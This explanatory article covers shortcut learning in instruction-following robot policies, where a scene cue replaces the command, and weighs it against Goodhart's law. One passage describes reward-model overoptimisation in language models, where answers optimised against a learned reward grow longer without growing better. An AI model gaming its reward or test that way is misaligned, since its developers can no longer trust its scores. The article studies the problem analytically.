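# Shortcut learning in instruction-following robots: when a cue replaces the command

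## How a robot is trained to act on an instruction

An instruction-following robot takes a command in ordinary language, such as "put the soup in the basket", and carries it out with one arm, two arms or a whole body. Shortcut learning is a fault that can arise during training, when the robot comes to depend on a feature of the training data other than the command that also predicts the right movement, such as the familiar arrangement of a table. The robot then performs well as long as the command is the one that usually goes with that arrangement. When somebody asks for something else at the same table, it may repeat the movement it learned there. Ordinary success rates may not reveal the fault at all, because of how these robots learn and how researchers test them.

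Language is an attractive way to instruct a robot because anyone can use it. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that older methods, such as programming control rules by hand, steering the robot remotely and designing a numerical reward for it to maximise, all need an expert. In some language-driven systems, a language model converts the command into a target position, and a classical motion planner works out the joint movements. In others, a single learned function maps images and words directly to movement. Research on shortcuts mainly concerns this second design.

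### Learning from demonstrations

Engineers call the learned function a policy and write it as

p(action | image, instruction)

which reads: the probability of each possible action, given the current image and the instruction. "Image" is shorthand here. In most systems it covers the pictures from one or more cameras together with the angles of the robot's joints. An action is a short list of numbers for the motors, such as how far to move the hand in each direction and whether to close the gripper.

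Most current policies learn by imitation, in a procedure known as behaviour cloning. First, a person steers the arm through a task by remote control while a computer records the pictures, joint positions and motor commands at every moment. For *LIBERO*, a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had human experts do this 50 times per task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for steering in three dimensions.

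Someone then has to label each recording with a sentence. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy of the same name, trained at the company Physical Intelligence, whose labels combined task names with finer notes on segments of about two seconds. For *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) gathered 481 datasets that robot builders had shared online. Some labels were unfilled placeholders or bare words such as "Hold" and "Up", and some datasets had no instructions at all. The researchers gave sample frames and the old label to a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, and had it write a short description. An instruction in the training data can therefore be a caption, written afterwards, for a movement that nobody requested in those words.

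The last step is the training itself. Each moment of each recording yields one example, consisting of the images at that moment, the sentence, and the movements that the operator made next. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, state the usual objective: adjust the network so as to maximise, on average over all the examples,

log p(recorded actions | image, instruction)

If the policy gives the recorded movement a probability of 0.5, the logarithm of that probability is −0.69; at 0.9 it is −0.11. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the average of these logarithms, so the recorded movement becomes more probable in similar situations. This score measures only how closely the policy matches the operator's movement, not whether the instruction contributed to the match.

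Policies usually predict a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. In π0, a chunk holds 50 actions, or about one second of movement at the robot's top rate of 50 actions per second. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the policy computes the next chunk from those pictures and the same instruction.

### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

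Recordings of robots are scarce compared with the text and pictures on the web. A policy trained on recordings alone would have very few examples of an object such as a soup can to learn from, and even fewer ways of referring to it. Most recent work therefore starts with a vision-language model pretrained on web data and trains it further to output robot actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and the pretrained model inside it is called the backbone.

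π0 is a convenient example of how the parts fit together. Its backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters. An image encoder converts the camera pictures into the same kind of internal code that the model uses for words, so that pictures and instruction can enter the backbone side by side. To this the developers added an action expert, a smaller set of 300 million parameters that reads the backbone's output and generates the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and shifts them in ten small steps until they form a usable action chunk, a technique called flow matching. The backbone brings its web training with it, whereas the action expert begins from nothing and learns from robot data only. Since the instruction enters through the backbone, any influence it has on the arm must pass from there to the action expert.

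Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, have no action expert. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and originally described each movement with seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper). It sorted each number into one of 256 bins and predicted the bins one after another, as a language model predicts words. This was slow. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) replaced the bins with a small output network that produces eight time steps of continuous movement in one pass, and made the model generate actions 26 times as fast. Many of the later experiments use their version, OpenVLA-OFT.

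Fine-tuning, the "FT" in that name, means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of demonstrations from the specific robot and tasks. OpenVLA's original training used a million recorded episodes, while Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 500 demonstrations for each group of ten tasks. A model with broad earlier training is therefore trained last on a narrow set of scenes, and most of the tests for shortcuts examine models after this step.

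The other policies that recur in those tests are variations on the same design. π0.5, the successor to π0, first turns the instruction into a subtask in words. Given "put away the dishes", it might generate "pick up the plate", and then compute the movement from the images and the subtask. Its developers trained it on a wide mixture of data, and household recordings from mobile robots made up only 2.4 per cent of that mixture in the first phase. SmolVLA is a small open model for cheap hardware. Its action expert reads only the first half of the backbone's layers, and it can be trained on a single graphics processor. GR00T is a family of humanoid-robot models from the chip maker NVIDIA. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the first release, which has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the backbone. The model's separate action module also generates actions by gradually refining random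 numbers.

Alongside these VLAs, recent studies test world-action models, which couple the generation of actions with a learned prediction of how the scene will change.

As of late 2026, the leading systems include π0.7, also from Physical Intelligence, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) enlarged the backbone to four billion parameters and the action expert to 860 million. They also expanded the prompt, which can include a picture of the desired next state of the scene and labels for the speed and quality of the movement, as well as the command. π0.7 follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training data. Ai and colleagues report that its predecessors often struggled to carry out even the instructions in their own training data without task-specific fine-tuning.

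On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the Google DeepMind model as the company's most capable VLA. In a test on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with 96 per cent success, according to a Chinese news report, which adds that Google did not give the number of trials (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). This figure measures how often the robot completed the job, which has little bearing on whether it would have done a different job on request. Google has opened the model to its robotics partners, but published tests for shortcuts have mostly used the earlier policies.

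### LIBERO and what its scores measure

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Liu and colleagues designed it in 2023 to study how robots learn a long series of tasks without forgetting the early ones. VLA researchers generally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. They fine-tune a policy on the demonstrations for a suite and then run it on the same ten tasks.

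Each task is scored automatically against logical conditions on the state of the simulated world. If the instruction is to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put the bowl in it, the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside. An episode succeeds once all the conditions are true at the same time. Kim and colleagues ran each task 50 times, or 500 trials per suite, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 per cent of them on average, against 94.2 per cent for π0. More recent policies do about as well or slightly better, though a policy can get such scores while hardly using its instructions.

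These are in-distribution tests: the scenes and instructions come from the same pool as the training data. The variation between scenes can be slight. In an example scene file printed by Liu and colleagues, the bowl always starts within a square five centimetres across. An out-of-distribution test uses combinations of scene, object and instruction that are absent from training. Such tests can differ greatly from one another. Black and colleagues changed the surroundings by testing π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. Another test could keep the surroundings the same and change only the request, and a policy might pass one of these tests and fail the other.

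For the question of shortcuts, the most important property of LIBERO is how its tasks are distributed over its scenes.

| Suite | What differs between the ten tasks | Tasks per starting scene |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on a plate, in differing layouts | One |
| Object | Which object to pick up and place | One |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same layout | Ten |
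| Long | Longer tasks with several steps, in various scenes | Almost always one |

In LIBERO's Goal suite, the opening picture is the same whether the task is to open a drawer or to move a bowl, so a policy needs the instruction to tell the tasks apart. In the other suites, the picture is nearly always enough to identify the task. Figures in *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) on how far a starting scene narrows down the task imply that hardly any two tasks in those suites share a scene. LIBERO is not unusual, since many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one object or one task, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

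In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the Long suite with the task sentences as input, then trained it again with a bare label such as "Task 5" in place of each sentence. They found no statistically significant difference in performance. Their explanation was that the encoded sentences served only to distinguish one task from another, which a number does equally well. The policy was a small network without a vision-language backbone, so the result does not carry over directly to VLAs, but it does show that a policy can do these tasks just as well with an input that names no object.

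In one of the Object tasks, for example, the instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and the scene contains the soup and five other objects. In a simplified version, a table holds a soup can, a sauce bottle and a basket, always in roughly the same places. Fifty demonstrations show the arm carrying the soup to the basket, all labelled with the same request for the soup. The training data also include demonstrations of the arm picking up the sauce on request, but only in other layouts.

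After training, somebody lays the table in the same way and types the request for the soup. The arm lifts the can and lowers it into the basket, and the simulator records a success. The policy may have used the word "soup" to select an object, located that object in the picture and sent the arm there. Or the look of the table may have been enough, and the arm would have fetched the soup whatever anybody had typed. The simulator records a success in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether the request mattered.

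## Why a policy can do well while ignoring the command

At the table with the soup and the sauce, two different rules would send the arm to the same can. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) describe the difference with four symbols in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. T is the task the instruction specifies, and A is the action. The complete image consists of U, the visual information needed to carry out the task, and Z, a visual cue with no bearing on the right action.

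A shortcut becomes possible when T and Z are statistically dependent in the training data, which the researchers write as I(T; Z) > 0. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Two policies can then fit the data:

- the intended policy, p(A | U, T)
- the shortcut policy, p(A | U, Z)

In the example, T is "fetch the soup" and U covers the positions of the can and the basket. Z is the familiar look of the table, which the shortcut policy treats as a sign of which task somebody wants. Both policies need U to steer the hand to the can. A shortcut policy can therefore be skilful, and may even work when the can is a few centimetres from its usual place, but it is flawed because it uses Z to select the task.

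The two policies behave differently only when a tester crosses the pairs. If training always combined task A with cue A and task B with cue B, the tester gives the command for task B with cue A present. Here, that means asking for the sauce at the table where the robot fetched the soup in every demonstration. The intended policy carries out task B, while the shortcut policy carries out task A. The definition covers only visual cues. A policy that uses the words to retrieve a memorised movement has a different fault, because it ignores U.

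### Models that did well with part of the input missing

Researchers in three other fields had already seen this pattern. In each field, they withheld an input that the task seemed to require and trained a model on the rest. The model still performed far better than they expected.

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. For *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained one model on the questions alone. It scored 48.2 per cent, against 54.4 to 60.4 per cent for three models that also had the photographs. Answering "yes" every time scored 27.4 per cent. The question-only model scored as well as it did partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs. They seldom asked about a clock tower unless there was one, so "yes" was correct for 98 per cent of the questions that began "Is there a clock".

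Goyal and colleagues then balanced the dataset. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one with a different answer. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get one wrong. The best of the three complete models, trained on the original data, fell in accuracy from 60.4 per cent to 54.2 per cent on the balanced set. This drop is stronger evidence than the question-only score because it comes from a model that had the photograph and still relied on the question.

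Later researchers went further and rearranged the same data into VQA-CP, in which each type of question has different common answers in training and in testing (*AdaVQA*, 2021). Many models did dramatically worse on it, according to *Loss re-scaling VQA* (2020). Newer models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy. That figure is not adjusted for lucky guesses, and it does not show how the models use an image when they have one. A second experiment provides more evidence about the data. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading models and the radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

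Textual inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, the classifier was right 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label and 89.3 per cent for the best model that saw both sentences. Workers had written one SNLI hypothesis per label for each premise, and certain words in the hypotheses predicted the label.

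*Lost in Inference* (2024) describes two harder tests that followed. HANS uses sentence templates that defeat simple rules such as counting shared words. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses to fool a current model. Give-away words remain even when a language model writes the data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI was right on 88 per cent of examples written by GPT-4, compared with 72 per cent on SNLI itself.

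The case closest to robotics is navigation. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) studied simulated agents that follow written directions through images of real homes. They trained one version of the agent with the directions replaced by zeros.

| Agent | Success in houses seen in training | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| With images and directions | 38.6% | 21.8% |
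| With images, without directions | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Fixed rule: face a random direction, take up to five steps forward | 15.9% | 16.3% |

In familiar houses, the agent without directions succeeded about four-fifths as often as the full agent. In new houses it did worse than the fixed rule, so most of what it had learned was specific to the familiar houses. On another benchmark, where the agent had to walk to an object mentioned in a question, the version that never received the question stopped slightly closer to the target on average than the version that did (4.11 metres away, against 4.17). Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers publish such reduced versions alongside every new model. Robotics researchers have since begun to do the same kind of test by training policies without instructions.

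These experiments mainly measure the dataset. A model trained without the premise shows how well the labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, but a model given both may still use both. The best complete model scored 20 points higher than Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier, which suggests that the premise contributed something. For robot policies, information theory sets a general limit on how large such a contribution can be.

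### What ignoring the instruction costs

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both derive this limit for VLAs. Here v is the image, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the image determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero.

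Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative average log-probability of the actions in the training data. The lowest loss a policy can reach on the training distribution is H(a | v, ℓ) if it uses the instruction and H(a | v) if it does not.

1. The cost of ignoring the instruction is the difference between the two, H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ). This is the definition of I(a; ℓ | v), the mutual information between action and instruction given the image.
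2. Mutual information is symmetrical. The instruction reduces uncertainty about the action by exactly as much as the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction, so I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).
3. The last term cannot be negative, since uncertainty about which of several instructions applies is never less than zero. Therefore I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

In words, ignoring the instruction can raise the best attainable loss by no more than the uncertainty that the image leaves about the instruction.

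Suppose that 95 per cent of the demonstrations at a certain table fetch the soup and 5 per cent fetch the sauce. Without the instruction, the best available prediction is soup with probability 0.95. Each soup demonstration then costs −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, and each sauce demonstration costs −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. The average is

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per demonstration.

Spread over a demonstration of 100 steps, this comes to about 0.003 bits per step. A policy that always fetched the soup would also succeed in 95 per cent of trials if the testers asked for the two objects in the same proportions as in the demonstrations.

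The per-step figure assumes that once the arm has set off towards the bottle, the image shows which task is under way, so the instruction matters only before the two paths diverge. This is usually fair. Xu and colleagues point out that one demonstration contains many frames but a single instruction, and that frames from demonstrations with different instructions rarely look alike. Even at a table with many possible tasks, the instruction may therefore improve the prediction at only a few moments.

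When the scene permits a single task, the bound is zero. Lian and colleagues show what happens then by rewriting the policy with Bayes' rule:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a) / p(ℓ | v)

If the image determines the instruction, both terms in the fraction equal one, leaving p(a | v), the prediction from the image alone. Lian and colleagues call this information collapse. On such data the intended policy and the shortcut policy reach the same loss, so training on that loss doesn't favor either.

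Instructions can improve a policy's predictions more when the training data are varied. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot recordings, once with the instructions and once without. The loss was 0.08 with them and about 60 per cent higher, at 0.13, without them, which suggests that the instructions helped the policy noticeably. The researchers, however, call the two values comparable and take them as a sign of visual shortcuts. These losses are squared errors in the predicted movement, so they cannot be compared directly with a bound in bits.

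### Scene entropy

The bound depends on how many tasks share a scene, and that can be worked out from a dataset before anyone trains a policy on it. Guo and colleagues propose a measure called scene entropy. They replace the instruction with a task label t, so that paraphrases of one command count once. They also replace the current image with a description s of the starting scene, which covers the objects, the areas where they may lie, and visible conditions such as an open drawer. Scene entropy is the uncertainty about the task once the starting scene is known:

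H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

The outer sum runs over the scenes and the inner one over the tasks in each scene. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with K tasks contributes log₂ K bits, weighted by its share of all the tasks.

Their own simulated benchmark, RoboFollow, has 75 training tasks in six starting scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. This gives

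(64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.78 bits.

The paper's main text lists one extra group of 16 tasks, which would bring the total to 91, but the calculation in its appendix uses the correct groups.

| Training data | Tasks per starting scene | Scene entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 1 | 0 |
| LIBERO Object | 1 | 0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 10 | 3.32 |
| LIBERO Long | 1, apart from one pair of tasks that share a scene | 0.20 |
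| Average of the four LIBERO suites | | 0.88 |
| RoboFollow | 16, 7 or 4 | 3.78 |

An entropy of 3.78 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks, and 0.88 bits to choosing among fewer than two. LIBERO's average is misleading because almost all of it comes from the Goal suite.

Giving every task the same number of demonstrations does not raise scene entropy. The ten tasks of the Object suite have equal numbers of demonstrations, so someone who has not seen the scene faces 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the task, but seeing the table removes all of it. Goyal and colleagues similarly argued that, for questions about images, making all answers equally common across the dataset would have achieved little because the answers also had to vary within each question.

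High scene entropy forces a policy to use some information from the instruction, but not necessarily much of its meaning, since a bare task number would work equally well. Policies trained on RoboFollow often failed when the layout or the wording changed.

### Why training might settle on the shortcut

Xu and colleagues go beyond the bound and conclude that training produces a policy that uses only the image. Such a policy is simpler than one that also uses the instruction, and its loss is almost as low.

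The bound alone does not support that conclusion. It shows that a shortcut policy can come close to the best loss, but the intended policy does at least as well, and training could end with either. The argument also has to assume that neural networks tend to adopt whichever predictive feature is easiest to extract. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and most of the evidence for it comes from image classification.

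*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Shah and colleagues in 2020, that used images made by joining two pictures. Images in the first class showed a handwritten 0 next to a photograph of a car, and those in the second showed a handwritten 1 next to a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Using larger networks or several standard robustness techniques made no difference. For a robot, the familiar table corresponds to the digit and the instruction to the vehicle.

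In that experiment the two features were equally reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, asked whether a network would choose the easier feature even when it was less reliable. Building on earlier work, including Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 account of shortcut learning, they distinguished two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

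The researchers generated artificial data with two features. One indicated the correct label 90 per cent of the time. The other was less reliable but more prominent, with a larger numerical scale in the input. They compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, because relying partly on a correlated cue can be statistically correct. When the difference in prominence was large enough, the networks preferred the less reliable feature. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and further layers strengthened it.

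Size had the same effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. They suggest that this may be why classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in pictures of textures, where networks often relied on a few coarse patterns even though a larger number of fine ones were more predictive.

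The scene fills every frame from a robot's camera, whereas the instructions for two tasks may differ by one word. If availability works the same way in VLAs, the scene has a large advantage over the instruction. The web training of a VLA's backbone should make the instruction more available than it would be to an untrained network, though the action expert doesn't get this benefit. The premise is plausible for VLAs, but these experiments don't establish it because they tested image classifiers rather than robot policies.

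Later work also shows that the bias is less uniform than the first experiments implied. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* re-examined networks trained on the joined pictures. It isolated the strongest components of what the networks had learned and found that the networks generally did respond to the vehicle, so a network can evidently learn a feature that has no visible effect on its answers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input. One choice steered the network towards the digit and another towards the vehicle, so the preference depends partly on the network's design. With enough training, though, the network again relied mainly on the simpler half. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a cue becomes more available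 as its correlation with the label rises, so predictivity and availability are not independent. On a robot dataset that nearly always pairs a scene with one task, this would strengthen the shortcut further.

How much data it takes to overcome the bias is the subject of *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026). They treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training labels. For N examples, the length of that description is

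bits needed to state the rule + N × average bits needed to correct its predictions

A simple rule takes less space to describe than a complex one but needs more corrections. The description's length is fixed, while the corrections add up as the number of examples grows. A learner of this kind therefore starts with the simple rule and switches to the complex one once the reduction in corrections outweighs the longer description.

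Suppose that, for the table with soup and sauce, the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to state than the shortcut, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. When the two tasks occur in proportions of 95 to 5, using the instruction saves at most 0.286 bits per demonstration, so it takes about 3,500 demonstrations to make up for the extra 1,000 bits. With an even split, the saving is up to one bit per demonstration, and 1,000 demonstrations are enough. If everyone always fetched the soup, the instruction would save nothing, and no number of demonstrations would be enough. On this account, the policy eventually changes to the intended rule unless the two rules have exactly the same loss, though a small difference in loss delays the change.

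Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape determined the label, while its colour was a simpler but less reliable cue. They report that, as the amount of data grew, neural networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data of the same kind can first stop a network from relying on a crude shortcut, then later lead it to learn a subtler one. With a great deal of data, the network can benefit from learning complicated cues that identify the environment where an example was recorded, and these cues fail in a new environment.

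In this theory, the amount of information needed to state a rule depends on what the learner already knows. That would fit the finding by Gerigk and colleagues that VLAs with different backbones, trained on the same data, differ widely in how often they take a shortcut. The starting state of the action expert also matters. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, first trained the action expert on images and movements without instructions, then added the instructions in a second stage. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, the policy succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 56 per cent when the action expert started from random weights. The method used only existing robot recordings and did not require collecting scenes in which the instruction carried more information.

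## Whether this is Goodhart's law

In the task with the soup and the sauce, the simulator checks whether the soup is in the basket. The robot's builders want to know whether it followed their command, but that is harder to measure, so they use the soup's position as a proxy. Goodhart's law is a well-known warning about such proxies. There are several proxies in shortcut learning, and whether it is an instance of the law depends on which one is meant.

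The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney. It states that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ..." (Goodhart, 2006). He was discussing monetary policy, where central banks had chosen monetary targets based on past statistical relationships that then broke down. He calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" in his own account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

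Both versions of the law apply only when pressure on a relationship causes it to break down. If the relationship would have broken down anyway, without anyone using it as a guide, the law does not explain the breakdown. Most of the disagreement about robots is over whether this condition is met.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They write G for the goal and M for the proxy, and imagine somebody who keeps only the options whose M is above a threshold. For robots, the options can be candidate policies. G is then how reliably a policy does what people ask, and M is its score on a test. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants:

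- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. A laboratory keeps the best of twenty policies after 50 trials each, and the winner does worse when the trials are run again.
- Extremal: the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails at extreme values. Up to a score of 90 per cent, better policies also follow commands better, but the last few points come from memorising where the objects stand.
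- Causal: somebody changes the proxy directly, without changing what made it informative. Robots that follow commands tend to turn their camera towards the named object, so an engineer programs every robot to do this, and they follow commands no better than before.
- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the proxy. A manufacturer knows that a buyer will go by the score, and trains its robot on the test scenes.

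The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it has little to do with shortcuts. Although more trials reduce the random error behind it, no number of trials at the familiar table will reveal that a policy ignores the command. Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies average 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing each policy 50 times adds a random error of about 5.7 points. If both are normally distributed, the expected real share of any lead over the average score is 3² / (3² + 5.7²), or 22 per cent, so a policy that scores ten points above average is likely to be only about two points better. With 500 trials, the real share rises to 74 per cent.

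El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure beyond some point does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large discrepancies are between goal and measure.

### Three stand-ins for obedience

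A proxy for "does what it was told" appears inside the policy, in its training, and in the competition between research groups.

| Place | The proxy | What applies the pressure | When the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the policy | A cue, such as the look of the table, in place of the command | Training increases the policy's dependence on the cue | Somebody gives an unusual command at the same table |
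| In training | The imitation loss, which measures the mismatch with recorded movements | The training algorithm lowers the loss step by step | The scene predicts the task so well that the command barely affects the loss |
| Between research groups | The success rate on a benchmark | Researchers keep and publish the designs that score higher | Designs gain points in ways that work only under the benchmark's fixed conditions |

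Nobody measures the cue or sets it as a target. It predicts the task because the person who collected the demonstrations chose both the layout and the task. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause, meaning that two quantities are correlated only because a third influences both. Once a user picks the command independently of the layout, the two no longer share a cause, and the correlation disappears.

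*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in language models. A reward model is a network that learns to predict how good an answer is. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Developers who then optimise answers against it get longer answers that are no better. This closely resembles a robot's reliance on a cue, but optimising the answers produces more of the cue, whereas training a robot policy does not change the table in the recorded pictures. The policy can influence its own cue only while it is running. As the arm moves towards the soup, the camera pictures increasingly resemble the soup demonstrations, which may keep the arm on that course.

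The imitation loss is a measure that the training algorithm optimises, and it can be a poor guide to what the robot will do. Lian and colleagues ran the policy they had trained without instructions, which had fitted the recordings fairly well, in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings. It succeeded in almost none of the trials, whereas a policy of the same design with instructions averaged 55.2 per cent. Some of that failure may come from the unfamiliar pictures rather than the missing instructions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a low loss on recorded data combined with poor performance once the policy controls the machine as typical of policies that rely on the wrong features.

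The best-documented case involving a benchmark score comes from visual question answering. VQA-CP, the rearranged set of questions, was meant to expose models that answered without looking at the picture. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) examined the methods that competed on it and called the situation a striking example of Goodhart's law. Most of the methods exploited the way the dataset had been built, which made answers that were common in training rare in the test. Many research groups also tuned their models on the test questions, because the dataset had no separate set for tuning.

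Teney and colleagues showed how much this helped by writing a program that did not use the picture. It took the first few words of the question and picked an answer at random, giving more weight to answers that had been rare in training.

| | Yes/no questions | Number questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, inverted | 83% | 49% |
| Best published method in their comparison | 73% | 31% |

The program got almost none of the remaining questions right. Its accuracy fell to 55 per cent on yes/no questions that resembled the training data. A test designed to catch one shortcut had become a target, and researchers had found another shortcut to scoring well on it. The same could happen to any test for shortcuts in robots.

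The evidence for such an effect is less direct in robotics. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* argues that current evaluations often reward memorisation, and reports that high-scoring models ignore changes in meaning yet fail after trivial changes in the surroundings. A success rate cannot filter out such models, as *PerturBot* (2026) also notes, because the models succeed wherever the conditions match the demonstrations.

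### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that shortcut learning is an instance of Goodhart's law is most convincing for the benchmark score. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers want policies that do what people ask. They cannot test every combination of scene and command, so they use a score.
2. Across the whole range of policies, a higher score goes with better command-following.
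3. Researchers push the score upwards, both by training policies and by choosing between them.
4. Some policies reach a high score by relying on the scene instead of the command, and the pressure on the score does not remove them.
5. Among the policies that survive this selection, the score therefore says little about command-following.

The first and third premises describe ordinary practice. The second is plausible because a policy that cannot grasp anything will neither score well nor carry out commands. An invented example shows how the second premise and the conclusion can both be true. Out of 100 candidate policies, 60 are clumsy and fail at most tasks. The other 40 are skilled and all score 97 per cent on a benchmark with one task per scene, but only 10 of them follow the command, while 30 infer the task from the scene. Choosing a high scorer raises the chance of getting a policy that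 follows commands from 10 to 25 per cent, so the score is informative. But the 40 skilled policies have identical scores, so selecting among them by score has no effect on command-following. This is the weak form of the law. If the policies that infer the task from the scene scored slightly higher than the rest, selection would favour them, and the strong form would apply.

The fourth premise is empirical. On LIBERO's Object suite, where each scene has a single task, Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions succeeded in 99.6 per cent of trials, and their policy with instructions succeeded in 98.8 per cent. The difference is small, but a researcher choosing by score would have picked the policy that never received a command.

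### The objection from distribution shift

The main objection to calling this Goodhart's law is that optimization does not make the cue less reliable. The look of the table predicts the soup task in the recordings just as well after training as before. If nobody ever asked for the sauce at that table, the shortcut would work indefinitely. It fails because a tester changed the combination of scene and command. Machine-learning researchers already call such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use distribution shift. On this view, the term "Goodhart's law" is more dramatic but adds nothing to the explanation.

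The objection is hard to dismiss because the extremal variant is itself close to distribution shift. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to "out of sample prediction", and *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. But in an extremal Goodhart effect, the optimisation itself moves the system into unfamiliar conditions. At the table with the soup and the sauce, the tester does that, so the objection succeeds for the cue inside the policy.

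Goodhart faced a similar difficulty with his own evidence. In 1973 and 1974 there was an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust, so some statistical relationships would have weakened anyway. He found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the relationships that had become targets. His reasoning suggests a test for robots, in which two policies, one trained under more optimisation pressure than the other, are exposed to the same change in conditions to see which fares worse.

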